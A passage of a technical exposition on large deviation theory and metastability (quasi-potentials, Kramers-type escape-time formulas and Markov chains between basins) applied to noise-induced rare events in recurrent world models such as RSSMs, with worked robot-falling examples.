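For a 16-step imagined rollout that starts at the attractor at 1, the minimum cost of reaching the boundary is 0.31, compared with the escape cost of 0.25. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this makes the exponential factor about 20 times smaller than the one for the escape cost, so the quasi-potential would exaggerate the risk of escape in such a rollout. The cost can be much lower for a rollout that starts partway up the slope.

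Discrete steps also allow routes with no counterpart in continuous time. In one of Högnäs and Jung's examples, the map sends positive states $x$ to $-ax$ and all negative states to 0, with $a$ below 1. Using noise to push the state directly from 0 to −1 has a cost of 0.5. With $a = 0.9$, the total cost falls to 0.28 if the noise first pushes the state up to about 0.50, the map sends it to −0.45, and a second push moves it to −1. On a line, a continuous path starting at 0 gains nothing by going up first, since it must pass through 0 again on the way down.

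### The action of a recurrent world model

For an RSSM with Gaussian latents and a fixed greedy policy, the noise-scaled prior rollout is $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_t)$. Let

$$u_t = \frac{z_t - \mu(h_t)}{\sigma(h_t)}$$

be the displacement of the latent from its mean, with each component measured in its own standard deviations. The action of a path $h_0, h_1, \dots$ is the cost of the cheapest displacements that steer the model along it:

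$$S = \min\Big\{\tfrac12 \sum_t |u_t|^2 \;:\; h_{t+1} = F(h_t, u_t) \text{ for every } t\Big\}.$$

If no displacements produce the path, its action is infinite.

Moving a latent by a given distance has a quarter of the cost where its learned standard deviation $\sigma$ is twice as large. All else being equal, the lowest-cost path therefore runs through states where the model predicts a wide range of outcomes.

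Klebaner and Liptser proved the large deviation principle for recursions of this form with one-dimensional states. They start from the principle for the noise, which is easy to prove because the draws are independent, and transfer it to the states using the contraction principle. Under the contraction principle, if a continuous function turns noise into states, the cost of a path is the lowest cost of any noise that produces it. *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* (2012) uses the same argument in several dimensions.

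The main requirement on the model is therefore that $F$ be continuous. Smooth networks with a policy that outputs a continuous action satisfy it. A greedy policy that picks the highest-scoring of several discrete actions does not, because a tiny change in the latent state can switch the action.

Kifer (1990), in *A Discrete-Time Version of the Wentzell-Friedlin Theory*, developed the wider theory for Markov chains. It covers random perturbations of deterministic maps and also of processes that are already random, and it yields some continuous-time results as corollaries. Faure and Schreiber (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, state the central assumption. There must be a continuous function $\rho(x, y) \ge 0$, the cost of moving from $x$ to $y$ in one step, such that for every open set $A$

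$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \varepsilon \log P_\varepsilon(x_{t+1} \in A \mid x_t = x) = -\inf_{y \in A} \rho(x, y),$$

with the limit holding uniformly over all starting states $x$. The action of a path is then the sum of its one-step costs. In the toy model, $\rho(x, y) = (y - F(x))^2/(4\eta)$. Under this and some further assumptions, Kifer proved that the chain's long-run distribution concentrates on the attractors of the noise-free map as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Faure and Schreiber extended the approach to chains with states they can never leave, such as extinction in a population model. A fall from which the robot's controller cannot recover would be a similar case.

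In continuous time, the quasi-potential solves a differential equation built from a function called the Hamiltonian. *Freidlin-Wentzell solutions of discrete Hamilton Jacobi equations* (2025) points out that discrete-time chains have no natural Hamiltonian. A recursion takes the equation's place. The cheapest path to $y$ consists of a cheapest path to some earlier state $x$ and one more step, so

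$$V(y) = \inf_x \big\{V(x) + \rho(x, y)\big\}.$$

Machine-learning researchers have already applied these ideas to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes a network's weights in small random steps. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) uses Freidlin–Wentzell theory to predict where the weights end up, and checks the prediction against 1,000 simulated runs of 20,000 steps on a small example. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses a quasi-potential to estimate how long the method takes to get close to the best solution. In both cases a smaller step size weakens the noise, so researchers can get closer to the limit where the theory holds, whereas a trained RSSM stays at $\varepsilon = 1$.

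### Why trained networks have no energy function

The calculation for the toy model depended on the landscape $U$. In one dimension, every smooth drift is the downhill slope of some landscape. In more dimensions this is true only if

$$\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial b_j}{\partial x_i}$$

for every pair of coordinates at every state. With 200 recurrent units, that makes 19,900 equations at each state, and nothing in ordinary training enforces them. A trained network's dynamics will therefore usually contain some rotation, which no landscape can produce.

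The quasi-potential still exists. Yan shows that, wherever it is smooth, it splits the drift of a continuous-time system into two parts,

$$b = -\tfrac12 D\,\nabla V + R, \qquad R \cdot \nabla V = 0,$$

where $D = \sigma\sigma^\top$ describes the noise. One part moves straight down the quasi-potential (allowing for the shape of the noise), and $R$ circulates at constant height. A trajectory returning to the attractor follows $-\tfrac12 D\nabla V + R$, whereas the minimum action path out follows $+\tfrac12 D\nabla V + R$. The noise has to reverse the downhill part, but it can use the circulation for free.

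For example, suppose a two-dimensional system spirals clockwise into its attractor. Its most likely way out is also clockwise, spiralling outwards. The return path in reverse would spiral anticlockwise, which is less likely because the noise would have to push against the rotation. Likewise, reversing a model's predictions of a robot recovering from a stumble doesn't give the most likely way for it to fall.

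### The Maier–Stein model

Rotation can also make the obvious route the wrong one. In Maier and Stein, in *The Effect of Focusing and Caustics on Exit Phenomena*, the standard example is the two-dimensional system

$$\dot x = x - x^3 - \alpha x y^2, \qquad \dot y = -y - x^2 y,$$

plus equal noise in both directions. It has attractors at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and a saddle at $(0, 0)$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. On the $x$-axis, the drift is the same as in the toy model. Only $\alpha = 1$ gives a landscape.

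With the toy model's noise, the straight path along the axis from $(1, 0)$ to the saddle has a cost of 1/4 for every $\alpha$. This is the lowest cost of any path up to $\alpha = 4$, above which two curved paths, one on each side of the axis, have lower costs. Maier and Stein's noise has half the variance for the same $\varepsilon$, so their costs are twice as large.

Maier and Stein (1995), in *A Scaling Theory of Bifurcations in the Symmetric Weak-Noise Escape Problem*, explain that the pull back towards the attractor weakens away from the axis, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it weaken faster. To see why the change comes at 4, one can shift the straight path sideways by a small amount $y(t)$ and calculate how its action changes:

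$$\delta S = \int \Big[\tfrac14\big(\dot y + (1 + x^2)\,y\big)^2 - \alpha\,x^2(1 - x^2)\,y^2\Big]\,dt.$$

The squared bracket is the action added by holding the state off the axis, and the term with $\alpha$ is the reduction from the weaker pull. For a shift proportional to $x(1 - x^2)$, the two cancel at $\alpha = 4$. For larger $\alpha$, this shift lowers the total action. The straight path is then still a stationary point of the action but no longer a minimum, so a numerical search that starts on the axis can get stuck there.

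The split also affects the quasi-potential. At $\alpha = 5$, candidate paths from the attractor cross on the axis at about $x = 0.3$. Between that point and the saddle, the quasi-potential has a crease, because the least-action path to points just above the axis differs from the one to points just below. The edge of the region where such paths cross is a caustic. Stein (2015) notes in *Large Fluctuations and Singular Behavior of Nonequilibrium Systems* that caustics cannot occur under detailed balance, the condition that every transition happens equally often in both directions in the long run. He also gives a test, based on the strength of the drift, for whether caustics change the escape path.

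Luchinsky, Maier and colleagues confirmed the split in *Experiments on Critical Phenomena in a Noisy Exit Problem* (1997), using digital simulations and a noise-driven electronic circuit that obeys these equations. The measured escape cost stayed level up to $\alpha = 4$ and then fell. At $\alpha = 6.67$, escaping trajectories followed one of the predicted curved paths, then relaxed along a different route after crossing the boundary.

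At $\alpha = 3.5$, the system has rotation, but the least-action path is still straight. Paths traced to a point on the axis and back followed the same line, but those to a point off the axis and back formed a loop. Finding the same route out and back along one jump therefore does not show that a network has an energy function.

### Noise that reaches only some directions

In the toy model and the Maier–Stein model, noise can push the state in any direction, but in an RSSM it enters only through $z$. The 2019 model uses 30 random numbers, so from a given $h$ the next state must lie on a surface of at most 30 dimensions inside a 200-dimensional space. Moving to any other state has infinite cost, which means it is impossible at every noise scale.

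The network's own dynamics can carry a push into other directions at later steps. Consider a memory with two numbers, $p$ and $q$, where $q$ stores the previous value of $p$:

$$p_{t+1} = 0.8\,p_t + u_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = p_t.$$

Noise acts only on $p$, so the state cannot go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ in one step. With enough steps, it can get there at a cost of 0.20 by raising $p$ gradually to 1 and holding it there for one more step. Reaching $(1, -1)$ costs 1.80, nine times as much, because $p$ has to go from −1 to 1 in a single step.

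The same reasoning works near any stable fixed point $h^*$ of a trained model. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to $h$, and $B$ the matrix of derivatives with respect to $u$, both at the fixed point. For small deviations,

$$V(h) \approx \tfrac12 (h - h^*)^\top C^{-1} (h - h^*), \qquad C = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B B^\top (A^k)^\top.$$

At small $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon C$ is also the covariance matrix of the state's fluctuations around $h^*$, so one can estimate it from a long rollout. Moving the state in a direction in which it hardly fluctuates has a high cost. If $C$ has no inverse, the noise never moves the state in some directions, at least in this linear approximation, and the cost of moving in them is infinite.

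Each step adds at most 30 new directions, so covering all 200 takes at least seven steps. It may take many more, or never happen, if part of the recurrent state doesn't respond to the latents.

These infinite costs affect some theorems, but the large deviation principle for paths still holds, because the contraction principle requires only that the states depend continuously on the noise. Chigansky and Liptser prove the same principle for continuous time in *The Freidlin-Wentzell LDP with Rapidly Growing Coefficients*, also without requiring noise in every direction.

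The assumption that Faure and Schreiber attribute to Kifer fails for an RSSM because the one-step cost $\rho(h, h')$ isn't continuous. It is finite on the 30-dimensional surface and infinite right next to it. Standard proofs about escape need something like this continuity because they rely on steering the state at low cost between any two nearby points close to the attractor.

One possible fix is to treat a block of seven or more steps as a single step. If the latents can push the state in every direction over the block, the cost of a block can be finite and continuous near the attractor even though the cost of a single step is not. One would have to check this condition for each trained model, including along the escape path, where the derivatives differ from those at the fixed point. If some directions remain out of reach, one could instead analyze only the states that the noise can reach.

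According to its abstract, the method in Kifer's paper can handle random perturbations of degenerate diffusions, which are continuous-time processes with noise in only some directions, even when the large deviation principle fails. This does not automatically cover an RSSM, and nobody seems to have checked whether an RSSM meets the paper's conditions.

The theory also usually requires a compact state space, meaning one that is closed and bounded, but this requirement is easier to meet. Klebaner and Liptser could not use the version in Kifer's 1988 book because it assumes compactness and their states could be any real number. The gated recurrent unit that an RSSM typically uses for $f$ keeps every entry of $h$ between −1 and 1 if it starts there, so its states stay in a compact set.

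Safety usually depends on the cost of reaching an unsafe set of latent states, such as all those in which the robot's body is close to the ground, rather than one exact state. The set's cost is the lowest cost of reaching any state in it, so the set can be just as unsafe when most of its states are unreachable. If all of them are unreachable from the walking region, the model will never predict a fall from there by chance, even if the real robot does fall.

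## Escape times and the Markov chain between basins

The escape cost is the exponent of the escape time. Write $\bar V$ for the escape cost and $\tau$ for the time a trajectory takes to leave the region around its attractor. The first part of Freidlin and Wentzell's exit theorem is

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\,\varepsilon\log \mathbb{E}[\tau] = \bar V,$$

so the mean escape time grows roughly as $e^{\bar V/\varepsilon}$. Individual escape times scale in the same way. For any $\delta > 0$, the probability that $\tau$ lies between $e^{(\bar V-\delta)/\varepsilon}$ and $e^{(\bar V+\delta)/\varepsilon}$ tends to 1.

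The theorem also predicts that, as the noise weakens, the probability that a trajectory leaves the basin close to the boundary point that takes the least noise to reach approaches one. If a model of a walking robot behaved like this, nearly all of its noise-induced falls would begin with the same kind of stumble.

Yan notes that none of this depends on the starting state, because trajectories settle long before they leave. For the same reason, the waiting times become exponentially distributed, as a constant escape rate requires. Berglund, Medvedev and Simpson (2024), in *Metastability in the stochastic nearest-neighbor Kuramoto model of coupled phase oscillators*, quote Day's result that the probability of waiting more than $s$ times the mean tends to $e^{-s}$. This is much more precise than the exit theorem's window, whose upper end is 22,000 times its lower end for the toy model at $\varepsilon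 = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

*Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (Aleksian and Villeneuve, 2025) lists the standard conditions. The region must contain one stable fixed point that attracts every trajectory starting there, the drift must point strictly inwards along the boundary, and the noise must act in every direction at the fixed point and on the boundary. A whole basin usually fails the second condition because its boundary contains a saddle, where the drift is zero. Later work extended the theorem to such regions. An RSSM also fails the third condition because its noise enters only through $z$.

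### The Kramers formula

An exponent alone doesn't give a number of steps. For a one-dimensional landscape $U$ with an attractor at $a$ and a saddle at $s$, the Kramers formula supplies the missing factor, called the prefactor:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(a)\,|U''(s)|}}\; e^{[U(s)-U(a)]/\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time to reach the other attractor. The time to reach the boundary is about half as long, because a trajectory at the saddle has an even chance of falling back.

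In the toy model, $U''(1) = 2$, $U''(0) = -1$ and the barrier is 1/4. The mean crossing time is therefore about $4.44\,e^{0.25/\varepsilon}$ time units, and each time unit is ten steps.

This is an approximation even for the continuous-time equation. In one dimension that equation also has an exact answer,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac1\varepsilon\int_{-1}^{1} e^{U(y)/\varepsilon}\int_y^\infty e^{-U(z)/\varepsilon}\,dz\,dy,$$

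which one can evaluate numerically and compare with the formula:

| Noise scale $\varepsilon$ | Kramers formula (steps) | Exact continuous-time mean (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 980,000 | 1,020,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,600 | 7,300 |
| 0.1 | 540 | 660 |
| 1 | 57 | 35 |

The formula is 4% too low at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ and 18% too low at 0.1. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is more than 60% too high.

Neither column includes a correction for the toy model's discrete steps. At small $\varepsilon$, a first-order correction for the step size $\eta = 0.1$ changes the times by only a few percent.

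In several dimensions, the Eyring–Kramers formula replaces the two curvatures with matrices. Let $H_a$ and $H_s$ be the matrices of second derivatives of $U$ at the attractor and the saddle, and let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the noise-free dynamics carries a state away from the saddle. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{|\det H_s|}{\det H_a}}\; e^{[U(s)-U(a)]/\varepsilon}.$$

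Escape takes longer when the basin floor is wide, because the state spends less of its time near the saddle, and it takes less time when the pass at the saddle is wide.

Trained networks usually have no landscape $U$. Bouchet and Reygner (2015), in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes*, put the quasi-potential in its place and found one additional factor,

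$$\exp\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F(\rho_t)\,dt\right),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the minimum action path. If the noise is the same everywhere, $F$ is the divergence of $R$, the part of the drift that circulates at constant quasi-potential. Escape takes longer if the circulation spreads neighbouring trajectories apart along the path, and less time if it squeezes them together.

Bouchet and Reygner's derivation assumes that the quasi-potential is smooth around the escape path. This excludes systems with a crease on that path, such as the Maier–Stein model at $\alpha = 5$, but they expect most systems to satisfy the assumption.

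Rigorous proofs cover fewer cases. *Metastability of non-reversible random walks in a potential field* (2016) gave what its authors believed was the first proof of an Eyring–Kramers formula for dynamics without detailed balance. According to Aleksian and Villeneuve, proving such a formula under Freidlin and Wentzell's general conditions is an open problem.

### Escape in noisy maps

An RSSM moves in discrete steps, and nothing in its training keeps them small. The closest results come from one-dimensional maps $x_{n+1} = f(x_n) + \xi_n$ with Gaussian noise. Demaeyer and Gaspard (2009), in *Noise-induced escape from bifurcating attractors*, calculated the minimum action over paths from the attractor to the unstable fixed point on the boundary. They then simulated 200,000 escapes and fitted an exponent to the growth of the mean escape time as the noise weakened. The fitted exponent agreed with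 the calculated action for all four maps they simulated.

One of these was the cubic map $y \to \mu y(1-y^2)$, which has two attractors when $\mu$ is slightly above 1. The toy model is this map with $\mu = 1.1$, rescaled by $x = \sqrt{11}\,y$. Their continuous-time approximation gives an escape barrier of $(\mu-1)^2/2\mu$, which is exactly 1/4 in the toy model's units. The approximation works well near $\mu = 1$ because the state moves little per step there.

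With larger steps, the continuous-time approximation can overestimate the action, which is unsafe because it makes jumps look rarer than they are. For the linear map $x \to ax$, with noise of unit variance at $\varepsilon = 1$, the exact minimum action to reach a distance of 1 from the fixed point is $\tfrac12(1-a^2)$. Treating time as continuous gives $1-a$ instead, which is 11% too high at $a = 0.8$ and a third too high at $a = 0.5$. A calculation for a trained model should therefore use the discrete-time action.

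Demaeyer and Gaspard (2013), in *Trace formula for activated escape in noisy maps*, added the prefactor to the escape rate. They started from the operator that advances a probability distribution by one step. When trajectories can escape for good, its largest eigenvalue $\chi_0$ is slightly below 1, and the escape rate is $-\ln\chi_0$. For weak noise, they expressed this rate as $A\,e^{-W/\varepsilon}$, where $W$ is the smallest action of any escape path. The prefactor $A$ depends on how strongly the map stretches distances at the unstable point and how quickly the action rises as the path shifts slightly.

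To test the formula, they simulated escapes at six noise levels and fitted $A$ and $W$ separately. They estimated the relative errors as follows:

| Map | Error in $W$ | Error in $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $f(x) = \mu x(1-x)$ | 4.3% | 26% |
| Exponential, $f(x) = \mu x e^{-x}$ | 4.6% | 23% |

A 4.3% error in $W$ can change the rate more than a 26% error in $A$, because $W$ is in the exponent. When $W/\varepsilon = 20$, the error in $W$ changes the rate by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.26 for the error in $A$. The two errors have equal effects when $W/\varepsilon$ is about 5.

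When steps are small, the rate simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\big(1-f'(a)\big)\big(f'(b)-1\big)}\;e^{-W/\varepsilon},$$

with $a$ the attractor and $b$ the unstable point. In the toy model the two slopes are 0.8 and 1.1, so the prefactor is 0.0225 per step, or one in 44.4, which agrees with the Kramers formula. All of these maps have only one dimension, whereas an RSSM's map has 200.

### What the exponent leaves out

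Yan writes that when noise is moderate, the missing prefactor is usually the largest source of disagreement between the theory and a simulation. In the toy model at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimated crossing time without the prefactor is 12 time units, while the exact value is 66.

The error can be far larger in high dimensions. Suppose two passes lead out of a basin in a 30-dimensional landscape, and one is twice as wide as the other in each of the 29 directions across the route. By the Eyring–Kramers formula, the wide pass has a prefactor $2^{29}$ times larger, or about 500 million. Since $\ln(2^{29}) \approx 20$, at $\varepsilon = 1$ more escapes go through the wide pass even if its action is up to 20 higher, in which case ranking the passes by action alone would pick the wrong one.

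The route that most jumps take therefore depends on $\varepsilon$. If one route has an action of 0.25 and another has an action of 0.30 but a prefactor 20 times larger, most jumps take the second route until $\varepsilon$ drops below about 0.017. Yan mentions that simulated transitions to turbulence in a fluid between two moving plates do not follow the minimum action path.

Even with the right prefactor, the formula needs further corrections when $\varepsilon$ is not small, such as the 18% correction in the toy model. These corrections can shrink slowly as the noise weakens, especially near a parameter value where the prefactor becomes infinite or zero. This happens in the Maier–Stein model at $\alpha = 4$, where the straight path stops being the path of least action and the factor in front of the exponential depends on $\varepsilon$ in an unusual way.

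If several paths tie for the lowest action, all of them contribute to the escape rate. A continuous symmetry produces a family of such paths, so the standard prefactor, which is derived for one isolated path, does not apply. For example, a robot's world model might have this symmetry if it predicts a fall in the same way whatever direction the robot faces.

### Why fast recovery does not rank attractors

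Examining the eigenvalues at each fixed point cannot replace these calculations, because the attractor with the fastest recovery is not always the most stable. Yan's simulated ecosystem recovers almost twice as fast at state B as at state A but spends only about 36% of its time near B. The model describes a food supply, such as plankton, and the animals that eat it. The food grows up to a limit, the animals eat more of it as it becomes plentiful until their appetite levels off, and crowding increases their death rate. State A has 1.4 units of food and 2.8 of animals, and state B has 4.9 and 4.1.

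In the Kramers formula, the curvature at the attractor, which sets the recovery rate, appears only in the prefactor. If two one-dimensional basins have equal barriers and equally curved saddles, doubling the recovery rate of one shortens its mean escape time by a factor of $\sqrt2$, contrary to what an engineer would expect.

For two attractors, the theory gives the ratio of long-run occupancies $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as

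$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\varepsilon\log\frac{\mu_A}{\mu_B} = V_{AB} - V_{BA},$$

where $V_{AB}$ is the cost of going from A to B. A higher occupancy for A suggests that leaving A costs more than leaving B. Yan cautions that the simulation used fairly strong noise so that it would contain enough transitions. The occupancies therefore indicate which cost is larger, but not by how much.

### A Markov chain on the basins

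With three or more basins, comparing escape costs can also mislead. Since trajectories settle much faster than they jump, one can ignore the details inside each basin and record only which basin the state is in. The record is approximately a Markov chain with one state per basin and jump probabilities

$$q_{ij} \approx e^{-V_{ij}/\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a model of a robot has three basins: walking (1), standing still (2) and lying on the ground (3). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

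| From | To walking | To standing | To the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (1) | – | 3 | 6 |
| Standing (2) | 4 | – | 7 |
| Ground (3) | 5 | 5 | – |

The lowest barrier to escape is 3 from walking, 4 from standing and 5 from the ground. The ground is therefore the hardest basin to leave, but the robot spends most of its time standing.

The Markov chain tree theorem gives the long-run share $\mu_i$ of basin $i$ as a sum over trees. Each tree has one arrow out of every other basin, and following the arrows always leads to $i$. The weight of a tree is the product of the jump probabilities along its arrows, and $\mu_i$ is proportional to the total weight of all trees that lead to $i$. The theorem is exact for any finite chain in which every state can reach every other, and *Freidlin-Wentzell solutions of discrete Hamilton Jacobi equations* confirms that it holds in discrete time.

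When each probability is exponentially small, multiplying probabilities means adding costs, and the cheapest tree dominates the total. Define

$$W_i = \min_{\text{trees to } i}\;\sum_{(m\to n)} V_{mn}, \qquad \mu_i \approx e^{-(W_i - \min_j W_j)/\varepsilon}.$$

With three basins, there are three trees for each destination:

| Destination | Trees and their costs | $W_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (1) | 2→1, 3→1: 9; 2→1, 3→2: 9; 2→3, 3→1: 12 | 9 |
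| Standing (2) | 1→2, 3→2: 8; 1→2, 3→1: 8; 1→3, 3→2: 11 | 8 |
| Ground (3) | 1→3, 2→1: 10; 1→2, 2→3: 10; 1→3, 2→3: 13 | 10 |

Standing has the lowest sum, so its share tends to 1 as the noise weakens. The barriers between basins happen to fit an energy landscape. The floors of the walking, standing and ground basins are at heights 1, 0 and 2. The pass between walking and standing is at height 4, and both passes to the ground are at 7. These high passes make the ground hard to leave, but also hard to enter.

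For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and every prefactor set to 1, a stay on the ground lasts 11,000 steps on average, compared with 3,000 for standing and 400 for walking. But the robot spends 87% of its time standing, 12% walking and only 1.6% on the ground.

Making it harder to get up changes the ranking. If the barrier to leaving the ground were 9 instead of 5, the sums for walking and standing would rise to 13 and 12, while the sum for the ground would stay at 10. In the long run the robot would then spend most of its time on the ground, even though it would fall no more often from walking or standing, because long-run occupancy depends on both the risk of falling and the difficulty of getting up.

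The long-run distribution also applies to times much longer than most rollouts. In the original example, a robot that starts in the walking basin has about a 0.03% chance of being on the ground after 50 steps. The long-run share of 1.6% is about 50 times higher, because reaching the ground for the first time takes nearly 700,000 steps on average. Analyzing short rollouts requires the escape rate of the starting basin or the action of paths of that length.

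Yan computes a similar case for a particle on a circle with three attractors and a steady circulation, so no energy landscape exists. The attractor with the highest escape barrier is again not the most occupied, because it is harder to reach. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the tree formula agrees with the exact long-run distribution.

Transitions may also pass through other basins. Berglund and colleagues studied a ring of oscillators whose stable states differ in how many full turns the phase makes around the ring. In a simulation with 20 oscillators, the system started with three turns and lost them one at a time until none remained. Strictly, the reduced chain uses the minimum action over direct routes that avoid every other attractor. Yan notes that the smallest tree sums are the same with the ordinary minimum actions $V_{ij}$, which allow routes through other basins and are easier to compute.

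### When the reduction is valid

Berglund (2023), in *Reducing metastable continuous-space Markov chains to Markov chains on a finite set*, proved a version for discrete-time processes, which include noisy maps. The proof has four main assumptions:

- The noise-free map has finitely many stable fixed points, and all other long-run behaviour consists of unstable fixed points.
- The noisy process satisfies a large deviation principle, and its one-step transition probabilities have a smooth density.
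- From anywhere, the process reaches any open set in a finite expected time.
- Near each stable fixed point, the noise mixes trajectories well enough for them to settle into a common distribution before they leave.

If the noise-free map has $N$ stable fixed points, the operator that advances probabilities by one step has exactly $N$ eigenvalues exponentially close to 1. One of them equals 1, and its eigenvector is the long-run distribution. The others correspond to slow exchange between basins. The remaining eigenvalues are clearly smaller and correspond to settling within a basin. If a trained model's spectrum has no such gap, settling and jumping do not happen on clearly separate time scales, so the model has no natural reduction to a finite Markov chain.

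Berglund's finite chain tracks the original process only when the process is in small neighbourhoods of the attractors, much like counting jumps from core to core. The difference between the chain's probabilities and those of the process stays exponentially small however long they run, which is a stronger result than a correct mean escape time. However, Berglund gives the transition probabilities only to exponential accuracy and leaves sharper estimates to future work.

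*Non-reversible Metastable Diffusions with Gibbs Invariant Measure II* (2020) uses Eyring–Kramers constants to construct the limiting Markov chain for continuous-time diffusions whose long-run distribution has a known exponential form, so the chain's transition rates include prefactors.

An RSSM does not meet the second assumption, because one step of noise perturbs the state in too few directions for the next state to have a density. Treating a block of steps as a single step might also help with this.

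A gait is a cycle, which poses a different difficulty. Berglund shows that if a cycle repeats after exactly $m$ steps, one can treat $m$ steps as a single step, so that each point of the cycle becomes a fixed point. If the gait's period is not a whole number of steps, it can trace out a closed curve without ever repeating exactly, and the theorem does not cover that case.

The reduction can also hold where the exponential formula does not. Marcondes and Vaienti (2026) proved in *Metastability of random maps* that certain one-dimensional maps with chaotic motion inside each region reduce to a finite chain under weak noise. Their result holds for any starting point in a region, whereas earlier results averaged over starting points.

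An earlier result by Dolgopyat and Wright covers maps with a small fixed disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ instead of noise. Chaotic trajectories in those maps keep coming close to the boundary, and the disturbance opens a small hole through which they escape. The jump rate is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so halving the disturbance only doubles the waiting time. A straight-line decay in a trained model's dwell times is therefore evidence of a constant jump rate, but it does not show that the rate falls exponentially as noise weakens.

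### Policies and tasks that change

So far the transition rule has been fixed, but a learning policy, a changing task or a planner can alter it.

Aleksian and Villeneuve extended the exit theorem to continuous-time processes whose drift and noise may vary in any way, as long as they always stay within a distance $\kappa$ of a fixed system. They proved that a small enough $\kappa$ keeps the exponent of the escape time within any chosen tolerance of the fixed system's exponent, and that exits still occur near the part of the boundary where the quasipotential is lowest. They give no formula for how small $\kappa$ must be.

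If the changes also vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the exponent equals that of the fixed system. The process only needs to stay close to the fixed system until slightly after the usual escape time, but the result then gives only a lower bound on the mean escape time. A few trajectories may not have escaped by then, and if the drift became much stronger, their long stays could raise the mean considerably.

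A small change in the exponent can greatly change the escape rate. In the toy model at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, lowering the barrier from 0.25 to 0.20 makes escape about seven times as frequent. If a learning policy has the lower barrier for a tenth of its training and the higher one for the rest, about 45% of all jumps would occur in that tenth, or 94% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A barrier computed for the average policy would therefore underestimate the risk of escape. This calculation treats the escape rate as a function of the current policy, which is reasonable only if the policy changes much more slowly than trajectories settle.

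Learning can also remove an attractor. In a tangent bifurcation, a stable fixed point and an unstable one merge and vanish. Demaeyer and Gaspard show that the escape barrier then falls as the 3/2 power of the changing parameter's distance from its bifurcation value. Halving that distance lowers the barrier by a factor of 2.8. If a policy update pushes a model's walking attractor towards such a bifurcation, jumps will become much more common well before the attractor disappears. The barrier instead falls as the square of the distance when two attractors merge with the unstable point between them, as in the cubic map, and as the cube when a stable and an unstable point meet and exchange stability.

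When the actions change about as fast as trajectories settle, there may be no fixed basins, and there is no long-run distribution for the tree formula to describe. A repeating sequence of actions is an exception, because one full repetition can be treated as a single step of a chain with fixed transition probabilities. For any other planned sequence, it is still possible to sum the action functional along a path, using each step's own map, and search for the path that reaches an unsafe state within the length of the plan with the smallest total.

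## Latent noise that is neither small nor Gaussian

The escape formulas hold in the limit as the noise scale $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but a trained RSSM runs at $\varepsilon = 1$. Its noise can still be weak, because the action of an RSSM measures displacements in the model's own standard deviations and the exponent depends only on the ratio $\bar V/\varepsilon$. An RSSM with $\bar V = 10$ has the same exponent as the toy model with its barrier of 0.25 at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, since both ratios are 10. The exponent is informative for an RSSM only if $\bar V$ is well above 1.

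In the toy model, the error of the Kramers formula grows from 4% to 18% as the barrier-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. At a ratio of 0.25, the exponential factor is only 1.3, so the formula's result depends almost entirely on the prefactor.

More latents can raise the threshold. Suppose 30 latents are sampled in a single step, and the smallest displacement that leads to an unsafe state is 4.5 standard deviations, which has an action of 10. If the unsafe states lie beyond a flat boundary in one direction, the probability of reaching them is about four in a million. If they lie beyond that distance in every direction, the probability is 92%, because a vector of 30 standard Gaussian numbers typically has a length of about 5.5. The exponent is the same in both cases. Real basin boundaries presumably lie between these extremes.

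Without knowing the boundary's shape, an engineer can check a trained model by measuring the mean escape time at several noise scales and plotting its logarithm against $1/\varepsilon$. Where the exponent dominates, the slope is close to $\bar V$. In the toy model, where the true barrier is 0.25, the slope is 0.33 between $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.1, 0.24 between 0.1 and 0.05, and 0.247 between 0.05 and 0.025.

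### Gaussian latents and the noise floor

The paper on PlaNet, the agent that uses the 2019 RSSM, gives little detail about the learned standard deviations, but code for such models often sets a minimum. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.models.model_based*, which implements the RSSM of PlaNet and the first Dreamer, uses a default minimum of 0.1.

With this floor, the model cannot learn a variance of zero, which rules out one form of memory. Hafner and colleagues note that a model with only random states could in theory store a memory by setting the variance of some components to zero, although training might not find that solution.

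Because the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.1, moving one latent by a distance $d$ in one step has an action of at most $d^2/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 50d^2$, or 12.5 for a shift of 0.5. But this minimum alone isn't enough to estimate the action needed to escape an attractor, because training determines the scale of the latents. If training places the latents for walking and falling ten units apart instead of one, noise of 0.1 matters far less.

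Experiments that vary $\varepsilon$ should scale the noise after applying the floor, because scaling the network's output first would leave noise of 0.1 in place at every $\varepsilon$. PyTorch's code makes this easy, since its prior network accepts random numbers drawn in advance, which the engineer can multiply by $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

Training only loosely constrains the rarest draws. The loss penalizes the gap between prior and posterior, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), only when it exceeds 3 nats in PlaNet or 1 nat in DreamerV3. If the prior gives a probability of 0.001 to an outcome that never occurs under the posterior, the gap grows by only about 0.001 nats. A model could therefore predict a spurious stumble once in a thousand steps with almost no effect on its training loss.

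### When the spread grows with distance

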